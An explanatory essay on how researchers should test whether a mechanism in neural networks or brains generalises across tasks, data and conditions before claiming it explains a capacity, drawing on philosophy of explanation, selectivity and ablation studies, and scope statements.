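# How to test whether a mechanism generalises before claiming that it explains a capacity

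## What it means to say that a mechanism explains a capacity

A capacity is something a system can do across many situations. People recognise objects, cars carry passengers at a chosen speed, and some computer programs label photographs. Neuroscientists, psychologists and machine-learning researchers often explain a capacity by identifying a mechanism, meaning the parts of the system that produce the capacity through what they do and how they fit together. The mechanism may be a type of connection or a circuit, which is a subset of a network's components that carries out one behaviour. Researchers also use the word more loosely for a way of training a system, since training shapes the parts. The evidence often comes from a single experiment, in which researchers add or remove the mechanism and measure how well the system performs. Such an experiment is evidence about the whole capacity only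 if the mechanism generalises, that is, if it has the claimed effect in circumstances other than those of the experiment.

A task is a defined problem with inputs, required outputs and a score. A dataset is the particular collection of inputs that the experimenter uses. A condition is any other circumstance of the test, and a setting is one combination of task, dataset and condition. For example, a car has the capacity to travel at the speed the driver wants on the roads that cars use, and part of the mechanism for this runs from the gas pedal through the throttle to the engine. An engineer could set the task of holding 80 kilometres an hour and score the car by how far it strays from that speed. The stretches of road in the trial serve as the dataset, and the wind, the fuel and the state of the spark plugs are conditions. Holding 80 kilometres an hour on a flat, dry road on a still day is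 one of very many possible settings.

For a neural network that classifies images, the capacity is usually object recognition. A common task is to give each photograph one of a thousand labels, and the score is the share of labels that are correct. The standard dataset for this task is ImageNet, which contains more than a million real-world images. Conditions include noise or blur in the images, the amount of training and the size of the network. One candidate mechanism is the class-selective unit, a unit in the network that responds much more strongly to one category, such as dogs, than to the others. Object recognition extends well beyond the thousand labels and includes recognising sketches, partly hidden objects and objects at dusk. Anyone who claims that class-selective units explain object recognition is therefore making a claim about many settings, and should state its scope, meaning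 the range of settings and systems it covers.

### Convolutional, feedforward and recurrent networks

An artificial neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Training changes these strengths until the network's outputs are close to the required ones. A convolutional network, best known from work on images, applies the same small filters at every position of the image to map where each filter's pattern occurs. A pooling step then keeps the strongest response in each small region of the map, so that the pattern's exact position matters less. Further layers repeat these steps on the previous layer's maps, and the last layer has one unit for each category. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (Lindsay, 2020) traces the design to Hubel and Wiesel's work on the visual cortex of cats, where some cells respond to a bar of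 light at one place and angle and others respond to the same bar at several nearby places.

Such a network is feedforward if signals pass only onward, from the image towards the label. In a recurrent network, signals also travel sideways within a layer or back to an earlier one, so the network processes the same image over several time steps. Researchers use ablation to find out what a part of either kind of network contributes. They disable the part, typically by setting its output to zero, and see what changes. A careful experimenter also disables randomly chosen parts for comparison, because any damage may lower the score.

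### What philosophers ask of such an explanation

*Functional Analysis* (Cummins, 1975) gives the classic account of how to explain a capacity. Cummins treats a capacity as a disposition, so to say that sugar can dissolve is to say that it would dissolve if put in water. A claim about a capacity therefore covers more cases than anyone has observed. To explain a capacity, one breaks it down into simpler capacities and shows how exercising them in an organised way amounts to exercising the original one. An assembly line can produce its product because each worker or machine can do one limited job and the jobs are done in the right order. Similarly, someone who can't cook can bake a cake by following a recipe in which no single instruction takes special skill.

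Cummins adds that an analysis is more interesting when the simpler capacities are much less sophisticated than the one they explain and very different from it in kind, because more of the explanation then depends on how they are organised. Explaining a network's recognition of dogs by a unit that responds to dogs does poorly by this standard. The unit does much the same thing as the network, and how it does so remains unexplained.

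Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, start from the parts of a system, whereas Cummins starts from what the system can do. They define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting state to a finishing one. In their example, a signal passes between two nerve cells when the first releases transmitter molecules, which diffuse across the gap, bind to receptors and so change the voltage of the second. The molecules and receptors are entities, diffusing and binding are activities, and the organisation includes the cells being close enough together for diffusion to work. If a researcher can name the stages but not the activity that leads from one to the next, the explanation has a gap. Machamer and colleagues call a mechanism regular when it works always or for the most part in the same way under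 the same conditions. That leaves open what happens when the conditions change, which a test of generalisation has to establish.

Woodward (2000) argues in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* that explaining an outcome means showing how it would have differed if certain factors had been different. The way to test this is to intervene on one factor. Any effect of the intervention on the outcome must pass through that factor, and the intervention must not be correlated with other causes of the outcome. A falling barometer goes with storms, but setting its needle to random positions does not affect whether storms occur. Many experiments on networks do not isolate one factor in this way. Adding recurrent connections may also add adjustable parameters, which could account for any improvement, so such experiments need a comparison network of similar size.

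Woodward calls a relation invariant if it continues to hold under at least some interventions. Its domain of invariance is the range of changes under which it holds. He borrows an example from the econometrician Trygve Haavelmo. A driver on a flat, dry road can establish fairly precisely how the car's top speed depends on the pressure on the gas pedal. In that setting, the pressure explains the speed. But the relation breaks down on a slope, in a head wind, with a different fuel mixture or after a mechanic has cleaned the spark plugs. The engineering principles behind the car hold through all of these changes, so on Woodward's view they give a deeper explanation.

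Invariance thus comes in degrees. One relation is more invariant than another if it holds under all the changes that the other does, and under some additional ones. If each holds under changes that break the other, this test doesn't rank them, and one has to argue about which changes matter for the subject.

In *What Is a Mechanism?*, Woodward (2002) applies the same idea to mechanisms. He argues that their parts behave in ways that are invariant under interventions, and that one can in principle change one part without changing how the others behave. The behaviour only has to be invariant under some interventions. For example, the friction on a block sliding down a plane is proportional to the force pressing the block against the surface. Woodward counts this as a genuine causal relation even though it fails if someone greases the plane. So a mechanism that works in one setting and fails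 in another may still have been a real cause in the first, though the failure limits the scope of the explanation.

### Four claims that researchers run together

It is easy to confuse four claims: that a mechanism is present, that it raises performance in one setting, that the system needs it in that setting, and that it explains the capacity. Work on class-selective units shows that some of these claims can be true when others are false.

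Presence is a matter of measurement. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, score each unit by a selectivity index,

SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest + ε),

where μ_max is the unit's average response to the class that excites it most, μ_rest its average response to all the other classes, and ε a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and a unit that responds to one class only scores 1. Selective units turn up throughout image classifiers, even in early layers. In a separate position paper Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, complain that researchers often move straight from such a finding to an account of what the network is doing. They assume, without checking, that a property of a single unit matters to the behaviour of the whole. It could as well be a by-product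 of training.

To show that the mechanism raises performance, researchers have to compare systems that have more of it with systems that have less. In the selectivity experiments, Leavitt and Morcos added a term to the quantity that training minimises so that they could raise or lower selectivity across all units at once. Raising it lowered accuracy in every network and dataset they tried. ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network, had selective units, but making them less selective raised its accuracy on a reduced version of ImageNet by over 2%.

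That result also depends on its setting. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, applied the same kind of penalty to a larger network, ResNet-50, trained on the full ImageNet. When they suppressed selectivity in the early and intermediate layers from the start of training, the network ended up significantly worse. Because the two experiments differ in network, dataset and the layers penalised, we can't tell from them which difference reversed the effect. They do rule out a general claim that selectivity helps or that it harms. The benefits of a training method can be just as narrow. Lindsay notes in the 2020 review that training on degraded images makes networks more robust to that kind of degradation but not to new kinds of noise.

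A system can also benefit from a mechanism without needing it, because it may do nearly as well by other means. Claiming that the system needs the mechanism therefore requires further evidence about what happens when the mechanism is gone. With ResNet20 and CIFAR10, a dataset of small images in ten categories, Leavitt and Morcos cut average selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 with no effect on accuracy. When they cut it by a factor of about 20, almost to zero, accuracy fell by about 2%.

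Ablation is the more common test of whether a unit is needed, and Leavitt and Morcos give two reasons to be cautious about it. First, several units may do the same job, so removing any one of them changes little and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that the job is unimportant. Second, ablation removes a unit from a network that had it throughout training, so it doesn't show whether a network trained without the unit would have learned to do without it.

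A network's need for a mechanism may even change as it learns. At successive points in training, Ranadive and colleagues ablated units in order of selectivity, starting with the most selective, and compared the damage with that from ablating units in random order. In two of the three blocks of intermediate layers, removing selective units clearly did more harm during the first few passes through the training data than later, though random ablation did even more harm at every stage. In the last block, the selective units remained important throughout. When the researchers introduced the penalty against selectivity only after five passes, final accuracy barely fell. Someone who ablated units only after training could easily have concluded that selectivity in the intermediate layers had never mattered.

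Even an ablation that clearly shows a component is needed for a behaviour does not by itself explain that behaviour. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) simulated the processor of an early video game console and removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time, checking after each removal whether the machine could still start each of three games. For 1,565 transistors, removal made no difference, and for 1,560 it stopped all three games. Removing any one of the other 385 stopped some games but not others, and a few of these transistors seemed specific to Donkey Kong or Space Invaders. In fact, no transistor in the chip is dedicated to a game. The transistors carry out simple operations such as addition, which a given game may or may not use, and Jonas and Kording point out that such a finding is unlikely to generalise to other games.

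A mechanism can explain a capacity without being necessary for it. The function of the left kidney is to clear waste from the blood, as Cummins observes, but a person with a healthy right kidney can do without it. An ablation that changes nothing is therefore weak evidence against a mechanism if the system may contain a backup. An explanation of a capacity must show how the simpler activities of the parts add up to the performance, and give some reason to believe that they do so across the situations the capacity covers. A single ablation does neither. A system may also rely on different mechanisms in different situations, in which case each explains only part of the capacity.

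### Why researchers test brain mechanisms in artificial networks

Many of these mechanisms are proposed for the brain, where neuroscientists often cannot manipulate the neurons they are interested in, and can rarely do so as precisely as they would like. *Grounding Neuroscience in Behavioral Changes using Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2023) describes artificial networks as "completely observable and controllable". A researcher can build a proposed mechanism into a network that performs the task and test whether this is enough to reproduce a change in behaviour seen in people or animals. Or the researcher can start with a network that already shows the change and look for the units responsible. In one study that Lindsay reviews, a network learned a complex task made up of simpler ones it had already mastered, much as mice do. Ablating the units that encoded the expected value of actions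 slowed this learning, while ablating non-specific units did not.

Lindsay judges that such results provide only "indirect support" for claims about the brain. One reason is that the units of these networks rarely correspond one to one with real neurons and leave out most of cell physiology, so the networks can at best show how a system might represent and transform information. Another is that different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Lindsay describes a study in which several forms of recurrence all reproduced the way human object recognition unfolds over time, each through different internal dynamics. The researchers could not tell from behaviour which form the brain uses, so they turned to brain scans, which suggested one form of feedback. A network that performs a task well with a mechanism shows that the mechanism can work in a system of that kind. Learning whether the brain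 performs the task in the same way still requires manipulating real neural circuits.

Successfully manipulating a system may not settle whether a mechanism explains its capacity. In *Using deep neural networks and similarity metrics to predict and control brain responses*, Grujičić and Illari examine an experiment in which researchers used a convolutional network to design artificial images and showed them to macaques, raising activity at chosen sites in a visual area of the brain above its usual maximum. They accept this as progress in predicting and controlling neural activity. But to explain object recognition, they also want to know which operation each part performs, and the two intervention studies they compare assign operations to parts in contradictory ways.

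## Stating the tasks, data and conditions that a claim covers

Suppose researchers build a convolutional network and set the first layer's filters by hand, so that each responds to an edge at a particular angle, like the cells Hubel and Wiesel found in cats. The network labels noisy photographs more accurately than an ordinary one, and the researchers conclude that edge detectors explain object recognition. Nobody can test that conclusion as it stands, because the researchers haven't stated which kinds of images it covers. If edge filters made no difference with drawings, the researchers could reply that they never meant to include drawings.

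### A template with five slots

To make such a claim testable, a researcher can complete this sentence: "In this *system*, the mechanism has this *effect* on this measure, across this *task class*, for this kind of *data* and under these *conditions*." The table shows how to complete it for the imaginary edge filters.

| Slot | What belongs in it | Entry for the edge filters |
|---|---|---|
| System | The kinds of network or animal | Feedforward convolutional networks of 18 to 50 layers |
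| Effect and its measure | Direction, size, score and comparison | At least 2 percentage points more correct labels than a matched control |
| Task class | A rule for which tasks belong | Giving an image one label from a fixed list of 10 to 1,000 everyday objects |
| Data | The kinds of input | Colour photographs in which one object fills at least a quarter of the frame |
| Conditions | Image quality, amount of training and so on | Random pixel noise up to a stated strength; at least 500 training photographs per label |

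A matched control is a comparison system that lacks the mechanism but is otherwise as similar as possible. Here it would be a network of the same size that learns its first-layer filters.

The completed sentence doesn't use the word "explains" because it is a claim about an effect. The researchers can add an explanation of how the filters contribute to recognition, but they have evidence for it only where the effect holds.

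An entry is precise enough if someone outside the project could use it to decide whether a new case belongs. For example, "ordinary photographs" is too vague, but could be replaced with "photographs in which one object fills at least a quarter of the frame". The task class is usually the hardest entry to write because nobody can list all the tasks, so it needs a rule for deciding which ones belong. The effect entry includes a number so that results can count against the claim. If the threshold is 2 points, a gain of 0.3 counts against the claim, provided that the researchers chose the threshold before they saw the results.

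Data and conditions can overlap. Swapping photographs for drawings changes the data, and adding noise to the same photographs changes a condition, but photographs taken at dusk could go under either heading. Either is fine as long as the statement of scope mentions them.

### What readers infer when a slot is empty

If the researchers don't name the system they studied, some readers will take the claim to cover all networks, and others will apply it to the brain because the filters resemble cells in the visual cortex. Even a claim about "convolutional networks" may be too broad, because suppressing class-selective units helped ResNet18 and harmed ResNet-50.

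If a claim doesn't name its measure, "improves recognition" could mean more correct labels, faster learning or mistakes that look more human. A network can improve on one of these while getting worse on another. Readers also need to know what the network was compared with, since beating a smaller network is much easier than beating a matched control.

If a claim doesn't specify which tasks it covers, readers may extend a result about labelling an object to finding it in a cluttered scene. A network can label a dog correctly while discarding most of the information about where the dog is, but it needs that information to point to the dog.

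If a claim about edge filters doesn't say what data it covers, it seems to include drawings and X-rays. Line drawings consist almost entirely of edges, so edge filters might help more with them than with photographs, or they might help less because any network would find the edges easily. An experiment on photographs can't show which prediction is right.

The conditions may matter most in this example. Readers told that edge filters help will probably think of clear images, but the tests used noisy ones. On clear images, the fixed filters might even do harm by preventing the network from learning better filters.

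Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, showed 432 people one-sentence conclusions from psychology and medicine and asked how widely each applied, on a five-point scale from only the people studied to all people. Some sentences were in the unqualified present tense, such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", while others were in the past tense or hedged. Participants rated the past-tense versions 0.36 points narrower on average and the hedged ones 0.30 points narrower. Biomedical researchers read the unqualified sentences 0.48 points more narrowly than laypeople did, whereas the language models ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 read them more broadly than laypeople did. These differences are modest, and the experiment varied tense and hedging rather than the entries of a template. Still, the results suggest that specialists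 shouldn't expect other readers to infer an unstated limit that their colleagues would.

### Constraints on generality

Psychologists have the same problem with claims about people. Simons, Shoda and Lindsay (2017), in *Constraints on Generality (COG)*, propose that every empirical paper include a statement identifying the populations of people, stimuli and situations to which its findings should apply, with reasons. They argue that without one, readers will assume the broadest possible generalisation. A methods section might record that the participants came from one university's pool of psychology students, but readers still wouldn't know whether the authors expect the same result from all students, all adults or all mammals.

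The statement covers the participants, materials, procedures and historical moment. For each, authors write what another researcher would have to keep the same to get the same effect, and what they believe to be irrelevant. They justify this with direct evidence or theory, but readers should treat a generalisation that rests on theory alone as not yet supported. Authors can't list every factor that might matter, but they should include the limits they know of, any that arise from the subject itself (such as an approaching election in a study of party loyalty) and any that experts would suspect, even if nobody has tested them. They end with a standard sentence saying that they have no reason to think the results depend on anything else.

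In one of their examples, bridge players expected to score better than they did, even though they accurately remembered their earlier scores. The sample statement extends this finding to other games of skill in which people regularly face the same opponents, with the caveat that the pattern may hold only for games that also involve luck, because luck affects any single session of bridge.

Stating these limits helps most when someone tries to repeat the work. *Constraints on generality statements are needed to define direct replication*, a 2018 commentary, points out that researchers often can't agree afterwards on whether a new study was close enough to the original to count as a direct replication, because they can interpret the differences in procedure either way. A statement written in advance removes the ambiguity. According to a blog post on *"The Generalizability Crisis" in the human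 sciences*, authors seem to remember their conditions only when a replication fails. Writing them down beforehand gives an author a better defence, because if the effect disappears outside the stated limits, the original claim still stands and the new study has helped to locate a boundary.

These entries apply to networks fairly easily. The participants become the networks, including the random values their training started from, and the materials become images or prompts. Procedures include the training method and the way of disabling a component. The historical moment also applies, since a company may update a commercial language model between experiments. However, the statement has no separate entry for the effect and its measure, which cause much of the trouble in research on language models.

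### Naming the quantity that the method measures

Statisticians use the word estimand for the exact quantity that a study sets out to determine. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want researchers who make claims about the inner workings of language models to name theirs. They define an estimand as a quantity that would answer the question of interest if one could compute it exactly. For the edge filters, it could be

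Δ(p) = A_edge(p) − A_control(p),

where p is a population of images and A is the share of them that a network labels correctly. If the researchers replace photographs with drawings, they change p and therefore the estimand, although they might describe both results by writing that edge filters improve recognition.

Joshi and colleagues compare the quantity that a claim calls for with the one that the method actually identifies. In activation patching, for example, a researcher overwrites the activity of some components of a language model, often with values recorded on another prompt, and checks whether the output changes. A positive result establishes that

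E_{x∼p}[P(y | do(h_S = h̃_S), x)] ≠ E_{x∼p}[P(y | x)].

Here x is a prompt from the population p, y is the output, h_S is the activity of the chosen components S, and "do" means that the researcher has set this activity to the value h̃_S. The left side is the average probability of the output with the intervention, and the right side is the average without it. If the researcher then reports that S is *the* mechanism for the behaviour, the claim leaves out p and so seems to cover all prompts. It also implies that the model needs S and that no other components could replace it, but the experiment did not establish either of these.

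The kind of evidence matters as well as the population. If a researcher can predict from the activity in one layer whether a model will refuse a harmful request, the activity is associated with refusal, but the model may not use it when refusing. If changing the activity changes how often the model refuses, the researcher has shown an effect on the prompts tested, but not that it will carry over to new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). A claim about what the model would have done with one particular prompt if its activity had been different needs even stronger evidence. Joshi and colleagues take this ranking of evidence from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

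In other fields, too, claims can cover more than their evidence does. *Interpretational errors with instrumental variables* (2025) examines a method for estimating a treatment's effect when researchers can't assign the treatment directly and rely instead on something that nudges people towards it, such as a lottery. Under the usual assumptions, the method gives the average effect among compliers, the people who take the treatment only because of the nudge. One study reported that compliers added an average of 1.6 schools to their application lists. If it had reported this result for applicants in general, its *claimed estimand* would have been the average over all applicants, which is a different quantity. Similarly, someone who discards every network that fails to train properly risks making a claim about all the networks from results that describe only those that trained.

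Joshi and colleagues estimated how common such gaps are by having the language model Claude Opus 4.5 compare wording with method for 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers, and people checked part of its work. In 53.5% of cases, the wording allowed a stronger reading than the method supported, typically because of verbs such as "encodes" or phrases such as "the circuit". The share falls to 47% if one excuses phrases that may be mere convention. The 53.5% figure is a rough estimate, since seven language models that repeated the classification produced figures between 34% and 66%. It also measures only wording, not whether the findings are correct, and several other groups have replicated findings from one of the papers with overstated wording.

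They offer a checklist for closing the gap. A researcher writes down the estimand, the kind of evidence the method provides, the kind the claim requires, the alternatives that remain open, the factors the experiment varied, and the range to which the claim applies "and not beyond". The sample answer for the range is subject–verb agreement in English in GPT-2 small, an early language model. This answer excludes larger models, other languages and other tasks, and it fills the template's slots for system, task class and data.

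### A vision study that states its scope

Tamura, Prokott and Fleming (2022), in *Distinguishing mirror from glass*, looked for a network that judges materials as people do. Polished mirrors and clear glass both get their appearance from their surroundings, so changing the scene or the object's shape changes the image completely. They used computer graphics to produce more than 750,000 images of mirror or glass objects, trained networks on these images, and asked people to rate some of the images on a scale from glass to mirror.

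On 1,000 images chosen at random, people were right about 78% of the time. A three-layer convolutional network did better, and its answers correlated with the average human rating about as well as one person's ratings did. But a much simpler program that used only eight statistics of brightness and colour was almost as accurate as people. Two systems that are usually right will usually agree, even if they use different cues.

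Tamura and colleagues therefore changed the measure, using rating experiments to assemble 265 images on which people agreed with one another but were right no more often than chance. A network could match human judgements on these images only by making the same mistakes as people. The researchers then searched thousands of feedforward networks with one to twelve layers. The networks resembled people more than the rival models did, and those with three layers came closest, but none had a correlation with human judgements above 0.54, compared with 0.61 to 0.81 for individual people. The team also used the same 265 images to choose the networks and to score them, which tends to inflate the scores of the chosen networks.

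In their discussion, they restrict even this resemblance to images like those used in training, which show a single floating object with a uniform mirror-like or glass-like surface. They support the restriction with a test on photographs of real metal and glass objects. The original three-layer network classified 43% of the photographs correctly and the most human-like network 49%. Both results are close to chance, and both networks tended to label the objects as glass.

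They suggest two reasons for the networks' failure on the photographs. Most of the photographs were close-ups without a clear boundary between object and background, unlike anything in the training set. The categories also differed, because the photographs showed metal rather than mirrors, and very little of the metal was as shiny as the mirrors in the training images. The first reason would limit the data that the claim covers. The second would mean that the task had changed, so the failure to recognise dull metal would be weak evidence about mirrors. The test can't separate these explanations because the photographs differed from the training images in both respects. Testing the networks on photographs of whole mirrors and whole glass objects would separate them.

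The study also found that accuracy depended on the images being upright, a condition that few people would have thought to list. Turning the images upside down reduced the most human-like network's accuracy by 7% on the random images. Light usually comes from above, so a mirrored object tends to reflect the bright sky in its upper half, while a glass object tends to invert the scene and look brighter below. The network seems to have relied on this difference. People also do worse with inverted images, so the network resembles them in this respect.

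### How broad a claim should be before anyone has tested it

Tamura and colleagues could set the limits of their claim after seeing where the networks failed. Researchers disagree about how much to claim before they have such results. One argument for starting broad comes from falsificationism, the view associated with the philosopher Karl Popper that theories earn their standing by surviving serious attempts to refute them. The claim that edge filters help with all images rules out more than the claim that they help with photographs, so more experiments could refute it. *There is no generalizability crisis* (2022) defends falsification as a well-established way of evaluating generality. It also objects that nobody can define the complete set of possible tests for a psychological concept, and that such a concept is more than its tests. Object recognition is such a concept, so a researcher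 who had to list every relevant task first could never propose a theory of it.

That paper is a reply to Yarkoni (2020), who argues in *The generalizability crisis* that a verbal hypothesis and its statistical test must refer to roughly the same set of observations, and that many psychology studies don't meet this condition. Whatever the statistics, a claim about all images misleads readers if the experiment tested only photographs. Simons and colleagues add that assuming generality first and finding the limits later has worked badly in practice. Strong claims tend to persist even after studies reveal their limits. When an effect fails to appear under a changed procedure, people often conclude that it doesn't exist.

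Distinguishing broad claims from vague ones resolves much of this disagreement. "Edge filters raise accuracy by at least 2 points on photographs, drawings and X-rays" is a broad claim, and a single good experiment on drawings could refute it. "Edge detectors explain object recognition" is harder to refute, though it sounds bolder, because its author can disown any task on which the filters fail. The falsificationist argument therefore supports broad claims only when they state their tasks, data and conditions. Stating a rule for which tasks a claim covers also answers the worry about listing every test, since the rule can cover tasks that nobody has thought of yet. But such a rule doesn't turn a conjecture into a finding, and the argument about misleading readers still applies to anyone who presents the two without distinguishing them.

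Parker (2017), in *Is overstatement of generality an Open Science issue?*, tentatively suggests a middle course for ecology. Authors would separately state the scope that their sample and design support and the wider scope they expect, and explicitly link the two. The wider statement would need further support, such as other studies or knowledge of the biological mechanism. For the edge filters, the *tested scope* might be networks of 18 and 34 layers, with noisy photographs of a hundred kinds of object. The *conjectured scope* might add 50-layer networks and drawings, on the grounds that outlines carry most of the information about an object's shape. The researchers would also name a result that would refute the conjecture, such as a gain of less than 2 points on drawings. Without these reasons and a refuting result, they could conjecture any scope they liked. Stating the two scopes separately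 keeps the boldness that falsificationists want and lets readers see which part has evidence behind it.

It is less certain that the labels would restrain authors elsewhere in a paper. Peters, Sherling and Chin-Yee (2024), in *Hasty generalizations and generics in medical research*, examined 533 studies in four leading medical journals. Authors acknowledged limits on how far their results generalise in 335 of them, but 52% of those papers still contained at least one claim that went beyond the population studied. The analysis found no association between acknowledging limits and making narrower claims. Claims that went beyond the population studied appeared in 84% of the *Lancet* papers and 19% of the *JAMA* papers. *JAMA* tells authors to avoid overgeneralisation and the *Lancet* asks them for a general interpretation, which may explain some of the gap, though the journals also differ in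 other ways.

The mirror-and-glass study has a milder form of this problem. Its abstract makes clear that the networks learned from simulated objects, and it only suggests that mid-level processing matters in human vision. But the paper mentions the failure on photographs only near the end of the discussion, so anyone who reads only the abstract won't learn of it.

The tested scope therefore belongs in the same sentence as the result, wherever the result appears, including the abstract. The past tense suits this sentence, as in "edge filters raised accuracy by 3 points on noisy photographs in networks of 18 and 34 layers". In the 2026 experiment by Peters and colleagues, readers took past-tense conclusions to apply less widely than present-tense ones and found them slightly more credible, but slightly less worth following up. Any conjecture about a wider scope can follow in a separate sentence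 beginning with "we expect".

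## Choosing the test settings and the controls

A stated scope usually covers far more settings than researchers can test, so they have to pick a few. They also have to decide what to compare the mechanism with. A bad choice of either can mislead even if every measurement is accurate. For example, the task may not require the mechanism, or the comparison system may differ from the original in several ways at once.

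### Varying several components together

Researchers usually change one component of an experiment and hold the rest fixed. Suppose the edge filters raise accuracy by 1 point on clean photographs, by 4 points on noisy photographs and by 2 points on clean drawings. Noise seems to add 3 points and drawings 1, so one would expect a gain of 5 points on noisy drawings. But the filters might lower accuracy there by 2 points, perhaps because noise breaks up thin lines. The gap between the expected and the actual result is the interaction,

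I = (g_noisy drawings − g_clean drawings) − (g_noisy photographs − g_clean photographs),

where g is the gain over the matched control. Here it is (−2 − 2) − (4 − 1) = −7 points. If it were zero, noise would change the gain by the same amount for both kinds of image. Nobody can calculate it without testing the fourth combination.

Nau, Schmid and colleagues (2024), in *Centering cognitive neuroscience on task demands and generalization*, argue that much brain research varies the images, for example, but keeps the instructions fixed, although the effect of one often depends on the other. Cells in the subiculum, a small brain region, respond to a combination of an animal's location, head direction and running speed, and how much each matters depends on what the animal is doing. A researcher who recorded the cells during a single task could easily mistake their responses in that task for their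 general function.

As a remedy, they propose multitask designs, which vary several components in combination. Their example crosses three sets of stimuli with three instructions and three kinds of response, which makes 27 conditions, ideally all with the same participants. Researchers then compare every condition with every other, for example by training a program to identify the stimulus from brain activity in one condition and checking whether it still works in another. They group conditions with similar results and ask which component best explains the groups. If conditions group by instruction regardless of the stimulus, the result generalises across stimuli but not across instructions.

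Such a design needs less data than 27 separate experiments would, because researchers can pool the results. Each instruction appears in nine conditions, and all nine help to estimate its effect. Nau and colleagues accept that nobody can vary everything, and they want theory to guide the choice of what to vary. With artificial networks, some components take almost no effort to vary. A researcher can test one trained network on photographs, drawings and any level of noise, but has to train new networks to vary the number of layers or the amount of training.

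### Near and far settings

A near setting differs from the original in one or two respects, and a far setting differs in many. A failure in a near setting has few possible causes. Success in a far setting is better evidence for a broad claim, but failure there is hard to interpret, as Tamura and colleagues found when their photographs differed from the training images in both framing and material. A sensible plan includes both kinds, and adds settings in between if the mechanism fails in the far one.

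Testing a mechanism only in settings close to the original can produce many successes without showing much about how far it generalises. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) measured what networks rely on by suppressing one cue at a time in the test images. They cut each image into square patches and shuffled them to disrupt shape, smoothed away fine detail to weaken texture, and converted images to grey to remove colour. They trained the same architecture, a ResNet-50, on each of 15 datasets.

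Disrupting shape reduced accuracy the most on five collections of everyday photographs, including one of flowers and one of pets. Testing only on these collections would have given five results in favour of the claim that these networks rely mainly on shape, but all five would have come from one kind of data. Removing colour caused a substantial drop in accuracy on most of the five medical datasets, and weakening texture did so on all five datasets of land seen from above.

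Many of the networks for everyday photographs in this comparison were pretrained on ImageNet, whereas those for medical images and land were not. This difference doesn't explain the result, because networks trained from scratch on everyday photographs relied on shape even more.

### Natural and synthetic images

Synthetic images let a researcher control the system's input exactly, but an effect may then depend on the images being artificial. Experiments on visual search have this problem. In these experiments, people look for a target, such as a red vertical bar, among distractors, such as green vertical bars. They often become slower or less accurate as the number of items grows. Psychologists call this a set size effect and often attribute it to limits on attention.

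Nicholson and Prinz (2022), in *Could simplified stimuli change how the brain performs visual search tasks?*, tested another explanation. Evolution and experience have adapted human vision to natural scenes, so plain bars on a black background might be hard to search simply because they are unfamiliar. They took four convolutional networks that had learned to classify natural photographs and retrained only the last layers to report whether a display contained the target. One of them, VGG16, was right 99.5% of the time with a single item and 79.3% with eight. When the same kinds of network were trained only on the search task, accuracy was almost always near perfect at every set size.

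A mismatch between natural and artificial images can't be the whole explanation for the effect, although these results seem to show that it is the cause. The researchers then ran the same test with natural photographs in both stages, which should largely remove the mismatch. They used the number of labelled objects in each photograph as its set size and tested the networks on finding people, chairs, dogs, cats or cars. Accuracy still fell with set size for people, chairs and cars, but it stayed about the same for dogs and rose slightly for cats. The decline was not significantly different from the one with artificial displays (p = 0.14).

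The natural setting provided about 6,000 training images, compared with at least 38,400 artificial displays, so a shortage of data might have caused the decline. It also had unequal numbers of images at each set size. Nicholson and Prinz could not rule out a shortage of data without a much larger set of photographs with every object labelled, but they could have tested that explanation by cutting the artificial displays to 6,000 and seeing how much the results changed.

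The choice of task also mattered. The researchers built VGG16 into an object detector, a program that proposes many possible objects and draws a box around each. With the usual criteria, it found the target every time at every set size. The same feature-extracting network showed a large set size effect in one task and none in the other. Anyone who had tested only the detector would have concluded that networks don't show the effect.

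### Pairs of tasks that differ in one demand

To test whether meeting a particular demand of a task uses a mechanism, researchers can compare two tasks that differ only in that demand. For example, they might show two objects side by side in one task and one after the other in the second, so that only the second requires memory. But a task may have demands that its designers didn't intend, or lack one that they did intend.

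This difficulty prolonged a dispute about the perirhinal cortex. This region belongs to the medial temporal lobe, which is essential for memory, and it receives signals from the ventral visual stream, the pathway that processes what objects look like. Some researchers held that the region also contributes to perceiving complex objects, and others that it serves memory alone. Each side could dismiss the other's results. If patients with damage to the region failed a perceptual task, researchers who held the memory-only view could say that the task had also required memory. If the patients passed, the other side could say that the images had been too simple.

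In 2021 Tyler Bonnen, Daniel Yamins and Anthony Wagner found a way to check what each task demanded, which Barense and Lee (2021) explain in *Perception and memory in the medial temporal lobe*. They used a convolutional network that predicts activity in the ventral stream as a stand-in for a visual system without a perirhinal cortex. They collected 30 published experiments in which people had to pick the odd one out from a set of images. According to Neuroscience News' *How Artificial Neural Networks Help Us Understand Neural Networks*, they gave the network the original images in the original order. For each set, they took the network's choice to be the image that produced the response least like the others, a procedure that involves no memory.

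The network performed at ceiling in 14 of the 30 experiments. The ventral stream should be enough for these tasks, so they could not show whether the perirhinal cortex contributes to perception. These experiments came from both sides of the dispute and included work by Barense. Patients had passed some of the tasks, probably because the images were too simple, and failed others, perhaps because of demands on memory.

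Another 14 experiments could test the claim, because the network couldn't fully solve the tasks. In these experiments, the patients' scores fell as the network's did, and people with an intact perirhinal cortex outperformed both. This supports the view that the perirhinal cortex contributes to perception, at least for some complex objects. Barense and Lee do not say how the team classified the remaining two experiments.

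The team sorted the experiments by the network's score, without using the patients' scores, so the sorting did not directly favour either side. Otherwise, discarding nearly half of a literature after seeing its results would be suspicious. The sorting does depend on the network being a good stand-in for the ventral stream. To check this, the team recruited new participants and compared their performance with recordings from the visual cortex of macaques. People again did better than the ventral stream's activity would allow, and the network's scores predicted those based on the recordings.

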